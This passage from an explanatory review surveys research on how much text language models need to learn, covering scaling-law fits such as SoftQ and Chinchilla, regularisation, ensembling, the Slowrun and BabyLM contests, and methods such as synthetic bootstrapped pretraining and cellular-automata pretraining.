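In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the training runs that come closest to using a human amount of text. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million distinct tokens. They tuned the number of epochs, the learning rate and the weight decay for each of the 20 combinations of model size and token count, so the larger models had the strong regularisation that Kim and colleagues found they need.

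Xu and colleagues found that training on 100 million tokens instead of 400 million raised loss more for larger models. The Chinchilla law predicts the same increase for every model, which is 0.35 when the law is fitted to their results. The formula they propose instead gives an increase of 0.26 for the smallest model and 0.44 for the largest. A small network can make less use of the extra text, so going without it raises its loss less.

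By the same numbers, going from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.44 when there are 400 million tokens, but by only 0.26 when there are 100 million. Extra size helps least when text is scarcest, which weakens the case for using size as a substitute for text.

Xu and colleagues call their formula SoftQ:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

U is the number of distinct tokens, however many times the model trains on them. In SoftQ, the number of skills a model learns is limited by its parameters or its text, whichever runs out first. The constant ρ controls how sharp this limit is. If ρ were very large, only the scarcer of the two would matter. With a smaller ρ, more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other.

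With N and U in billions, the fitted version is

L = 0.306 + (39.3/N^0.796 + 92.4/U^0.697)^0.179

SoftQ has the same number of constants as the Chinchilla law but fits much better. When Xu and colleagues fitted both to the results for the three smaller amounts of text and predicted the results for 400 million tokens, SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. SoftQ also did better on the results of Kim and colleagues.

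The outer power cancels again, so the saving is (1 + 0.697/0.796)^(1/0.697), or about 2.5. With the constants fitted to Kim and colleagues' results, it is 1.7. These figures are for models that all make the same number of passes over their text, so that computation is proportional to N times U.

As with the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the saving depends heavily on the size of the starting model. The best split for 400 million tokens is a model with about 180 million parameters, or only about two distinct tokens per parameter. An infinitely large model would need 4.4 times less data than the smallest model in the study, but only 1.25 times less than the largest. Starting from 20 tokens per parameter, SoftQ predicts a saving of about a factor of 13, but the starting model would have 20 million parameters, fewer than any model that Xu and colleagues trained.

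The table compares the savings when each formula starts from its own compute-optimal split.

| Formula | Training runs | Saving from infinite size |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law, published constants | Hoffmann and colleagues | 8.5 |
| Chinchilla law, refit | 240 of the same runs | 7.1 |
| Chinchilla law | Videau and colleagues | 8.1 |
| Coupled formula | Videau and colleagues | 2.7 |
| Chinchilla law | Farseer | 14 |
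| Coupled formula | Farseer | 7.7 |
| Formula of Kaplan and colleagues | Kaplan and colleagues | 2.4 |
| SoftQ | Xu and colleagues | 2.5 |
| SoftQ | Kim and colleagues | 1.7 |

None of these savings reaches 50, the low end of the fairer estimates of the human advantage. Savings exceeded 50 only from the overtrained start, where a model of ordinary size can get most of the gain.

### How far to trust the formulas

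All these limits depend on extending a curve well beyond the models used to fit it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs from earlier papers and looked for alternative constants that fitted each set at least as well as those the standard procedure had found. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, estimates from equally good fits of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

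Some of that disagreement arose because the standard procedure hadn't found the best fit. But on an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible that still differed by a factor of 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla law on the original runs and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in computation grew between the runs used for fitting and the runs being predicted.

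These errors could go in either direction, so they aren't a reason to think size alone could close the gap, but they make 7.1 much less certain than its decimal place implies. The saving of 3.6 from a model ten times the size of Chinchilla is a safer estimate than the limit at infinity, although even that model would be 44 times larger than any in the original fit.

The largest training runs may not help much in estimating how far size can replace text, because developers often scale up at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that such runs can't separate the effect of size from the effect of data, and that adding an interaction between the two to the scaling law makes the problem worse. A laboratory that scales this way could predict its next model's performance accurately and still have little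 idea how much text a larger model would save.

The formulas also describe particular ways of training. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers usually keep the architecture and training data fixed when they fit a scaling law, and that the formula's constants can change if either one changes. Keeping them fixed suits a test of size alone. But changing a single training setting can shift the whole curve, as changing weight decay did for Kim and colleagues.

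Gwern's catapulting proposal would change far more than one setting, and none of these runs trained a model that way, so the formulas can't rule it out. Gwern could accept Patel's whole calculation and still keep the proposal. Patel's argument is strong against adding parameters and changing nothing else, but it is little help in judging whether a different method would need a very large network to work.

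Finally, the formulas predict loss, which is only loosely related to what people mean by intelligence. Loss counts every token, including names, dates and web clutter that no child learns. By 2022, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token, so a person could not match Chinchilla's loss. A network trained on 200 million tokens might likewise have a poor loss and still reason well, although nothing in the scaling laws suggests that it would.

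Small differences in loss are hard to interpret too. Xu and colleagues tried a change in training that lowered their largest model's loss by 0.03. Its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, rose by ten percentage points, while most of its other scores barely moved. Even the BoolQ gain is not very impressive, because the original model had scored 45 per cent, which is worse than guessing. A sevenfold saving in the text needed to reach a given loss could therefore mean a much larger or smaller saving in the text needed to learn a particular skill.

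## Experiments that enlarge the model while the data stay fixed

Scaling laws can only estimate how much training data an unlimited increase in model size would save. A more direct test is to train larger models on the same text and measure how far the loss falls.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) reports about 400 such training runs, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. It found that four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text. It also fitted a scaling law that discounts each later pass, as well as parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the text. Extra parameters lose value faster than extra passes. Under this law, an infinitely large model counts as only 6.3 times the compute-optimal size, so for a single pass, enlarging the model can reduce the text needed by a factor of at most about 2.2.

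Xu and colleagues point out that the study used the customary weight decay of 0.1 throughout, so that figure may be too low. Larger models overfit more, so weak regularisation makes extra parameters look less useful than they are. The formula also predicts that loss will fall with every extra pass over the data, but real models eventually get worse. Kim and colleagues note that the earlier group knew this and left most of the overfitted runs out of the fit.

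### Unlimited size on 200 million tokens

To compare the sizes fairly, Kim and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, number of epochs and weight decay for each one until changing any of them no longer helped. The smallest model, with 150 million parameters, did best with 16 epochs and a weight decay of 0.8. The largest, with 1.4 billion, had done worse than a smaller model under the usual settings. It did best with 8 epochs and a weight decay of 3.2.

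With these settings the loss fell steadily with size, following the curve

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. Each doubling in size roughly halves the distance to 3.43. The Chinchilla law has an exponent of about 0.35, so size helps much faster here, but the benefit also runs out much sooner. By this formula, the model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the limit, and a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses could gain only that last 0.04. The curve rests on just four model sizes, though repeating the experiment with different random seeds moved the estimated limit by no more than 0.02.

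To convert loss into an equivalent amount of data, Kim and colleagues also trained models with the usual weight decay on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, choosing the best model size and number of epochs each time. They estimate that this standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.43. It would need 2.09 times as much to match the largest model they trained, so the result depends little on extrapolating to infinite model size.

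Only part of that gain comes from size. The standard recipe reached 3.75 at its best size, while a well-regularised model with 300 million parameters reached 3.57. More than half of the improvement from 3.75 to 3.43 therefore did not require an unusually large model. By interpolation from the published figures, using the 300-million-parameter model was equivalent to having about 1.6 times as much text, and enlarging it without limit adds a further factor of about 1.5.

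The split of the gain between size and regularisation would look different if the model had been enlarged first, because size barely helped without stronger weight decay. The effect of each depends on the other, so the gain can't be divided exactly between them.

### Why several models beat one larger model

Kim and colleagues then used extra parameters differently, by training several models of the same size on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each model had its own random starting point and saw the text in its own order. Three models of 300 million parameters, only 900 million in total, did better than 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

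A small example shows why averaging helps. Suppose that one model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 in one passage and 0.02 in another, while a second model does the reverse. Each has an average loss of 2.3. If we average their probabilities, the right token gets 0.26 in both passages, and the loss falls to about 1.35. Two models that made the same mistakes would gain nothing. The benefit depends on disagreement, and separately trained models disagree partly because each has overfitted in its own way. (The Stanford group averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, which has a similar effect.)

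Chance errors are only part of the explanation. Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li about data in which any of several features can give the right answer. For example, either the grammar or the subject of a passage might reveal its next word. A model that has learned to use the grammar already gets most training examples right, so further training does little to teach it to use the subject. A larger model can also fail to learn the second clue. Separately trained models may learn different clues, and their average then uses both.

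In line with this, large ensembles did better when their members were trained with about twice as many epochs and half the weight decay that worked best for a single model, which left each member more overfitted. This lowered the estimated limit for an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models from 3.34 to 3.27. But the members can't be too small, since even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter models would do worse than one very large model.

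If both the size and the number of models grew without limit, the estimated loss would be 3.17, equivalent to having 5.17 times as much text. This estimate is an extrapolation based on another extrapolation. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text.

| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Loss | Worth in text | Gain over the row above |
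|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay, best size | 3.75 | 1 | |
| 300 million parameters, tuned regularisation | 3.57 | about 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, tuned regularisation | about 3.46 | 2.09 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited size, one model | 3.43 | 2.29 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited size, unlimited number of models | 3.17 | 5.17 | 2.3 |

Ensembling contributes the largest factor, but not through size alone. Even if five models of 1.4 billion parameters are counted as one network of 7 billion whose parts don't communicate, the parameters help because of how they are arranged and trained.

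Most of the gain also remains when the extra parameters are removed. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, keeping 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage. When they used a single 300-million-parameter model as the teacher instead, a student of the same size did about as well as the estimated limit for an infinitely large model. Since neither teacher nor student had more than 300 million parameters, something other than size can produce the whole benefit that the curve predicts for unlimited size.

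The combined recipe's advantage stayed above a factor of five at every amount of text up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest that it would stay roughly constant with more text. That is encouraging for developers, but a factor of five is only a tenth of the lowest of the fairer estimates of the human advantage.

Kim and colleagues report a much larger data saving, of 17.5 times, in another setting. They continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a model already trained on a great deal of text, on mathematical material, keeping every model the same size. An ensemble of eight trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 per cent for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of their method, because the model with more data used an earlier group's settings. On the 4 billion tokens, processing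 less text before each update was enough to raise the average score from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent. Stronger weight decay didn't help in this setting.

### Other settings that change the value of size

The batch size, which is the amount of text a model processes before each update, affects how useful extra parameters are. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models of three sizes on 1 billion tokens, retuning the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each batch size.

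| Parameters | Loss with batches of 512 sequences | Loss with batches of 64 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.416 | 3.332 |
| 474 million | 3.136 | 3.093 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.124 | 2.977 |

Increasing the model from 474 million to 1.5 billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.116 with small batches but by only 0.012 with large ones. Someone who had tried only large batches would have concluded that making the model larger had almost stopped helping. The medium-sized model with small batches also beat the largest model with large ones.

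Min attributes the difference to noise. A small batch gives only a rough estimate of the best direction to adjust the parameters, and this noise makes it harder for the model to memorise particular passages. Batches of 16 sequences were too small, because the model made so many updates that it overfitted anyway. At the best batch size a weight decay of 0.3 was enough, so the thirtyfold increase that Kim and colleagues needed isn't a general rule, and different forms of regularisation can partly substitute for one another.

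The order of the text also matters. Kim and colleagues kept the same order in every pass. In Min's largest model with small batches, reshuffling the text between passes lowered the loss from 3.011 to 2.977. Cutting documents into new sequences each time and regularising the table that represents individual tokens lowered it further to 2.946. With all these changes, the largest model could train for 32 passes before it began to get worse, and the smallest for 240.

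Small batches leave less work to share among processors at each step, which limits how much adding processors can speed up training. Min roughly extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters would need more than 20 years to learn nearly everything it could from 10 trillion tokens, even on about 6,000 processors. The extrapolation goes far beyond the models in the study, and Min treats it as an illustration.

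Xu and colleagues found another form of regularisation that helps large models more than small ones. In masked-input regularisation, the model trains on each passage twice, once as written and once with random tokens blanked out, and has to predict the next token both times. A model that has memorised a passage's exact wording will do badly when some of that wording is missing, so it has to rely on patterns it can still recognise without the missing tokens.

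They tested this on 100 million tokens with five model sizes and five random seeds for each, keeping the strong weight decay. It lowered the loss every time, by about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and about 0.03 for the two largest. They estimate that, at unlimited model size, the gain equals that from training on about 1.3 times as much text. It also worked on computer code, using settings chosen for ordinary text. In the largest model, the biggest improvements came after unusual contexts such as rare names and garbled web text, even when the next token was common.

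This work grew out of a debate about diffusion language models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a passage instead of predicting tokens from left to right. Two groups reported in 2025 that diffusion models outperformed ordinary ones when text was scarce, which suggested that the usual training objective might use data inefficiently. Xu and colleagues reproduced the result. At 257 million parameters and with the usual weight decay, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. Strong weight decay lowered the diffusion model's loss to 3.48, but the ordinary model improved far more, to 3.42.

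The diffusion model's loss is an upper bound on its true value, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable and the ordinary model may not be ahead. The diffusion model also used a weight decay tuned for the ordinary model. But most of the original gap came from comparing a method that resists overfitting with one that hadn't been properly regularised.

### Slowrun's attempt to reach 100 times

*NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest to find how much a model can learn from 100 million tokens of web text. Its main track has practically no limit on computation, and the lowest loss wins. The company Q Labs started the contest in February and aimed to cut the data needed a hundredfold by the end of the year.

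In March, Q Labs reported that ten models of 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in all, had matched what a standard model normally learns from 1 billion tokens, using a tenth as much data. By June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) had raised the data saving from 10 times to 12.9 times in *q0*.

The multiples come from a reference curve of the loss that standard models reach when trained on 100 million to 2 billion tokens. Applying the curve to the contest's earlier records shows where the improvement came from.

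| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Worth in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model of 2.7 billion parameters, strongly regularised | 3.402 | 3.9 |
| 27 February | Eight such models averaged | 3.264 | 5.2 |
| 5 March | Changes of architecture and longer training | 3.166 | 6.9 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the one before it | 3.126 | 8.0 |
| 19 March | Reuse of middle layers, retuning, larger members | 3.045 | 10.1 |
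| 23 April | More models, further changes of architecture and training | 3.001 | 12.1 |
| June | Many saved copies from five training runs | 2.987 | 12.9 |

Total size can't explain most of this improvement. The first ensemble had 21.6 billion parameters and was equivalent to training on 5.2 times as much text, while the March ensemble had only 18 billion and was equivalent to 10 times as much. More than half of the earlier models' parameters were outside the main stack of layers, so that stack, which does most of the processing, may have grown even though the total shrank. But one of the most productive changes was to run the text through the same middle layers several times, which makes a network deeper without adding parameters.

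Q Labs saw the same dependence on regularisation as Kim and colleagues. Without enough of it, a model with 1.4 billion parameters beat one with 2.7 billion. The contest's 15-minute track began with a 300-million-parameter model that scored 3.428, close to the 3.402 of the model nine times larger. By late April, better methods had brought the short track's score down to 3.332, below the larger model's original score. The comparisons between tracks weren't controlled, since the tracks allow different amounts of training and the methods changed between entries.

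The headline multiple also depends on a weak starting point. The reference models reach only 4.73 on 100 million tokens, while one of Mandal and colleagues' models, with 1.8 billion parameters and the improved architecture, reached 3.80 after a single pass and 3.37 after four. On the reference curve, matching the four-pass result would take about 4 times the text. Everything added after that, including all the ensembling, raised the multiple by another factor of 3.2. Kim and colleagues measured their multiple of 5.17 against a carefully tuned recipe that already repeated the text, so the two multiples aren't directly comparable.

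The June method builds an ensemble with less compute. Mandal and colleagues start a few models from different random numbers and train each for a long time, repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. They save a copy of each model at the end of every two-epoch cycle. Later copies learn partly from the text and partly by matching the previous copy's predictions. The researchers then use a small amount of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the average.

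With 256 passes in total, this reached a loss of 3.003, while eight independently trained models with the same number of passes reached 3.048. The loss was 3.028 without learning from the previous copy. The 12.9 result took 960 passes and 480 saved copies. The models also did better on three simple tests of knowledge and reasoning, and Mandal and colleagues put the saving there at 16 times. That number is much less certain because the last step from 14 to 16 depends on a gain of about a quarter of a percentage point, which is within the error of the tests.

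The rising and falling learning rate, combined with heavy weight decay, resembles Gwern's catapulting proposal. If catapulting worked at this size, very long training might have produced a copy that generalised much better than the rest. Mandal and colleagues found instead that training drifted away from good solutions in late cycles and the individual copies got worse. This is only weak evidence against Gwern, who proposes a network more than 5,000 times larger and expects the benefit to appear on hard problems before it appears in average loss.

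Progress towards the target of a 100-fold saving in data has been slow since March. The April record used roughly 350 times as much processor time as the first entry and achieved about three times the saving in data. The target is still nearly eight times the June result, and even the reference curve stops at 20 times.

### Vision and reinforcement learning

Experiments outside language give a more favourable picture of what ordinary networks can learn from human amounts of data. In *Scaling may be all you need* (2023), Emin Orhan trained vision networks with up to 633 million parameters on up to 5,000 hours of video, most of it filmed from a person's point of view. The networks learned by filling in hidden parts of the images, with little built-in knowledge about objects. Orhan varied network size, the amount of video and image resolution, then extrapolated the trend in all three. He estimated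 that a network with 2.5 billion parameters could recognise objects about as well as people after 20,000 hours of video. By LeCun's count, a child has been awake for that many hours by the age of five.

Nobody trained that network for the study, and three things grow together in the estimate, so it can't show the effect of size alone. But 2.5 billion parameters is tens of thousands of times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. If the estimate is roughly right, a network far smaller than the brain could learn this particular skill from a child's experience.

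Reinforcement learning after pretraining is a better test of marginal efficiency, because the models already have general knowledge. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They used GRPO, which scores a group of attempts at each problem, and measured each model's error rate on 500 new problems.

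On a logarithmic scale, the error rate fell in nearly a straight line as the number of training problems increased. The slope, which Tan and colleagues call learning efficiency, was steeper for larger models. They describe it with the formula

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N_0/N)

where K_max is the steepest possible slope and N_0 is the size at which a model reaches half of it. A model twice that size reaches two-thirds of the maximum, one four times the size reaches four-fifths, and one eight times the size reaches eight-ninths. Each doubling therefore adds less than the one before. In the experiments, the gains were clearly shrinking above 32 billion parameters. When they compared models on equal computation instead of equal data, the 32-billion-parameter model was even ahead of the largest one early in training, because a smaller model can take more steps for the same cost.

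The formula fitted the smaller Qwen models well enough to predict the slope of the largest, and it also fitted a set of Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. But each family has only one model above 32 billion parameters, so the evidence for an upper limit comes mainly from the shape of the curve. Extending that curve to a model with trillions of parameters would be risky.

The larger models had also learned more during pretraining, so they began reinforcement learning with better answers and had more successes to learn from. What a model has already learned matters apart from its size. The largest Llama model reached about 50 per cent accuracy after training, while the largest Qwen model, which is almost the same size, reached about 59 per cent.

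Tan and colleagues also found that repetition is much less harmful here than in pretraining. When they kept the total number of training examples constant, they could use each problem 25 times with no clear loss of accuracy, but using each one 100 times caused overfitting. A likely reason is that the model writes new attempts on every pass, so it doesn't see exactly the same material again. This supports the reply to Patel that many attempts mostly require computation and need not require many distinct problems. However, training on mathematics barely improved programming or science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

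### Why larger models learn more

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, attribute the benefit of size to reduced competition between common and rare material. They begin with a simple network that learns several tasks at once and has room for only N features. They define a feature's utility as how often its task comes up multiplied by how much the feature helps with that task. They prove that the best such network keeps the N features with the highest utility.

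For example, suppose one task makes up 95 per cent of the data and another makes up 5 per cent. In each task the first feature is worth 1, the second a quarter, the third a ninth and the fourth a sixteenth. A feature's utility is its worth multiplied by its task's frequency, so the common task's features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of only 0.05. A network with room for four features will use them all on the common task, however much data it sees, so it needs room for a fifth to learn anything about the rare task.

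Huang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in small networks trained on 32 tasks. The narrower networks failed at the rarest tasks even though they could have represented any single task, and training ten times longer didn't help.

They then looked at what happens between one rare example and the next. A small network learns something from a rare example, but it still makes errors on the common tasks, and correcting them overwrites what it has just learned, so it has to start again with the next rare example. A large network has already learned the common tasks well, so they cause only small adjustments, which leave what it learned from the rare example largely intact. In one test the researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time. During each gap, small networks lost what they had learned about the task, while larger ones kept more of it and built on it when the task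 returned.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they mixed invented tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex, and tasks interfered less with one another in the larger models.

This is a plausible reason why a big brain would help a child, since a child learns most of what they know about a subject from a few widely separated experiences. But Huang and colleagues distinguish their claim from one about sample efficiency. They show that small models can fail to learn something even with unlimited data, whereas the question about people is how they learn from so little. Their theory assumes a constant supply of fresh examples, so it leaves out overfitting, which limited the largest models in most of the experiments with fixed text.

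Q Labs offers a different explanation that does apply when text is scarce. Many possible networks fit a small dataset perfectly, and some do so with simple rules that carry over to new text. The company speculates that larger networks are more likely to learn simple solutions and that strong regularisation increases this tendency. That would explain why size helped Kim and colleagues only after they had raised the weight decay, but the contest wasn't designed to test this explanation.

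Reduced interference could also explain why the benefit of size runs out. Once a network has room for every feature it can learn from a small body of text, more room doesn't help. In the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to 200 million tokens, a single model nearly reaches that point at 1 to 2 billion parameters.

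## Changes of method that save data at a given model size

Once adding parameters no longer reduces the amount of data a model needs, researchers have to change something else, such as the training objective, the architecture or the training material.

### What the BabyLM contest found

The BabyLM contest limits training text to 100 million words in its main track and 10 million in a smaller one, but entrants can change almost anything else. For the third round, in 2025, the organisers also capped the total words a model could process, counting repeats, at 1 billion in the main track and 100 million in the smaller one, which is ten passes over a full-sized corpus. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier entries had improved with more passes, which favoured teams with more computing power, and that children don't hear the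 same text dozens or hundreds of times.

Both winners on the language tests changed the training objective. The main-track winner was a diffusion model, which fills in blanks. The winner on 10 million words also filled in blanks, but its training program hid the tokens that the model found hardest to predict. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, still had the highest score in the main track after the organisers retrained it under the new limits.

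GPT-BERT is trained on the same text in two ways: predicting the next token from the tokens before it, and filling in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. The organisers also trained GPT-2, an ordinary transformer that only predicts the next token, for the same ten passes. The table gives average scores on the language tests, using the version of GPT-BERT that mostly fills in hidden tokens.

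| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT | 57.3 | 63.0 |

GPT-BERT scored about eight points higher than GPT-2 when both were trained on the same text, while ten times as much text raised either model's score by about six points. GPT-BERT therefore did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million, although it had 31 million parameters and GPT-2 had about 124 million. On these tests, the change of method reduced the data needed by more than a factor of ten.

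The saving would probably be smaller against a stronger baseline. Charpentier and colleagues call GPT-2 a naive baseline, and its learning rate was low enough that it may not have learned all it could. GPT-BERT also has part of its input hidden during training, which makes memorisation harder. Xu and colleagues found that diffusion models lost most of their apparent advantage once the ordinary model had enough weight decay, so some of GPT-BERT's advantage might disappear if GPT-2 were trained with more weight decay.

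Curriculum learning, which usually means training a model on easy text before hard text, was again the most popular approach and again didn't produce the best results. A likely reason is that reordering the text adds no information. After ten passes the model has seen every sentence ten times regardless of order, while a new training objective changes what it can learn from each pass. Children also learn most of their language from conversation that nobody has sorted by difficulty.

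Learning from a teacher's reactions, another idea borrowed from childhood, has had limited success so far. In the winning entry of a new interaction track, a small model continued a story and a larger Llama model scored the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring continuations more likely. The organisers conclude that such methods don't yet work as well as training on ordinary text.

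The models come closer to people on some tests than on others. Some did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. On GLUE, a set of reading and inference tests for which the models get extra training, they still fell short of people. They did worst on tests of basic knowledge of the world, scoring below 60 per cent where guessing gets about 50. A hundred million words seem to be enough for a network to learn most English grammar but very little about the world.

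The models also couldn't learn reliably from examples in a prompt. The organisers had hoped to use prompting instead of extra training for GLUE, but gave up because the models had seen too little text. They cite a finding that induction heads, which this kind of learning relies on, form only after a model has processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. This is a bigger shortfall than a few points on GLUE, because children can learn a new game from an explanation.

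*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps both word limits for the fourth round and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

### Writing new text from the same corpus

Ordinary pretraining treats each document as if it were unrelated to the others. But a paper that describes the transformer and a program that implements it are about the same thing, and a model could learn from the connection. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to extract this extra information by having a model write new documents.

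One method starts by searching the pretraining corpus for pairs of documents on similar subjects. A model already pretrained on that corpus is then trained further to produce the second document of a pair when given the first. This model generates new documents from those in the corpus. From a forum post comparing coffee houses in San Diego, for example, it wrote an essay about espresso machines and a promotional article about the city's cafés. A new model is then trained on a mixture of the real and synthetic text.

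Yang and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple probability model. Suppose that both documents, d₁ and d₂, come from some shared concept c. The probability of the second given the first is then

P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ P(d₂ | c) × P(c | d₁)

where the sum runs over all possible concepts. To predict the second document well, the model has to work out which concept lies behind the first. Ordinary pretraining never asks for that inference across documents.

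The test used a model with 3 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of distinct real text. Every version trained on 200 billion tokens in total. The baseline repeated the real text 20 times, while an "oracle" trained on 200 billion distinct tokens. The new method repeated the real text 12.5 times and used 75 billion synthetic tokens once each. The baseline answered 47.7 per cent of questions correctly on average. The new method raised this by 2.3 percentage points and the oracle by 5.5, so the method recovered 42 per cent of the gain from having 20 times more distinct text.

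It recovered 48 per cent with 50 billion distinct tokens and a trillion in total. A later version added a model with 6 billion parameters, which recovered 58 per cent. The oracle in these larger runs had only 482 billion distinct tokens, about ten times as many as the baseline, because the group had no more data.

If each doubling of the text adds the same amount to the score, these percentages suggest that the method is worth roughly 2 to 2.5 times as much text. The oracle had 20 times as much text as the baseline, but because repeating text up to four times does little harm, it would probably have done almost as well with 50 billion distinct tokens repeated four times. That is only five times what the baseline had, which gives the range of 5^0.42 to 5^0.58. Using the full 20 times would give as much as 20^0.58, or 5.7, which is probably too high.

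The larger runs also look less impressive at predicting web text, where the 6-billion-parameter model recovered only 29 per cent of the oracle's improvement and the 3-billion-parameter model 17 per cent. The figure of about 60 per cent comes from averaging six question-answering tests on which the gains were small. The synthetic text beat the oracle on two of those tests, which suggests a good deal of noise.

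Synthetic text also introduces errors. In the smallest experiment, 15 per cent of the generated documents contained factual mistakes, compared with 2 per cent of real ones. The rate fell to 9 per cent with more training data and to 6.5 per cent with the larger model.

### Training on cellular automata first

Text contains facts about the world, but it also gives a network practice at general skills such as noticing and continuing a pattern. A model might be able to learn those skills from data that cost almost nothing and contain no language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests this with moving patterns on a grid.

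Their grid has 12 rows and 12 columns, and each cell is in one of ten states. A tiny neural network computes each cell's next state from the current states of that cell and its eight neighbours. The researchers set the network's weights at random and never train it, so it acts as an arbitrary rule. Applying the rule repeatedly produces a sequence of grids. They discard sequences that a standard file-compression program can shrink to half their size or less, because they are too simple. Each two-by-two block of cells then becomes a token, and a transformer learns to predict the next token.

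Every sequence follows its own rule, so memorising earlier sequences helps little. The transformer must infer the rule from the part of the sequence it has already seen and then apply it, much as a language model does when it learns a new notation from a prompt.

After 164 million tokens of this, Lee and colleagues kept most of the trained parameters, reset the ones that represent individual tokens, and began ordinary pretraining on text. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 98 billion tokens of educational web pages, ended with 6 per cent lower perplexity than one that started from random parameters. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss was about 0.06 lower. The first model needed 1.6 times fewer tokens to match the second's final result, even counting the grid tokens.

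A short warm-up on real text helped less, even with ten times as many tokens. Lee and colleagues suggest that a network that starts with text spends its early training learning shallow patterns, such as which words tend to appear together, while the grids offer no such shortcuts.

Most of the benefit is in the attention layers, which determine how a token draws on earlier ones. Resetting those layers after the grid training lost more of the gain than resetting any other part. The grid training also produced 22 times as many heads that match earlier patterns as random starting parameters contain. These heads are a main component of induction heads. The BabyLM models seem to have had too little text to develop this ability, so grids might help them more than they helped the models of Lee and colleagues, which trained on between 4 and 98 billion tokens of text, far more than a child encounters.

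Improvements on reasoning tests were small or uneven. With 32 attempts at each problem, accuracy on a set of school mathematics questions rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent, and the gain in programming wasn't statistically significant.

### Modelling text as a sequence of thoughts

People usually forget the exact wording of a sentence soon after hearing it but remember what it meant. A transformer, by contrast, keeps a separate record of every token in its context. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) presents a model that works more like human memory.

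Their model predicts one sentence at a time. It compresses each finished sentence into a single list of numbers and stores this summary in a memory that holds the last 40. While predicting later sentences, it can use these summaries but not the original words. If a poor summary leads to a bad prediction several sentences later, training adjusts the parameters that produced the summary. When the researchers blocked those adjustments, perplexity worsened from 29.8 to 35.0.

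The saving in data is small. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland trained models with 85 million parameters on 12 to 50 million tokens of Wikipedia, and estimate that a matching GPT-2 would need 5 to 8 per cent more text to do as well. With 50 million tokens, their model reached a perplexity of 23.2, compared with 24.0 for GPT-2. Just marking where sentences begin and end lowered GPT-2's perplexity to 23.7, which is more than a third of the gap between the two models. Both models used a weight decay of 0.01, far below the value Kim and colleagues found best for scarce text, so the comparison may also favour whichever design overfits less.

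The architecture saves more in parameters. In a separate set of runs, GPT-2 needed 33 to 42 per cent more parameters to match the new model. The new model also made faster progress on a simple test of understanding, in which a model reads that Michael's son is John and must name John's father. But after 50 million tokens of training, it still gave the wrong name a higher probability on average.

### Practice inside a world model

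The largest data savings occur in tasks where an agent acts and sees the result. The agent can use its early experience to learn a world model and then do most of its practice in that model.

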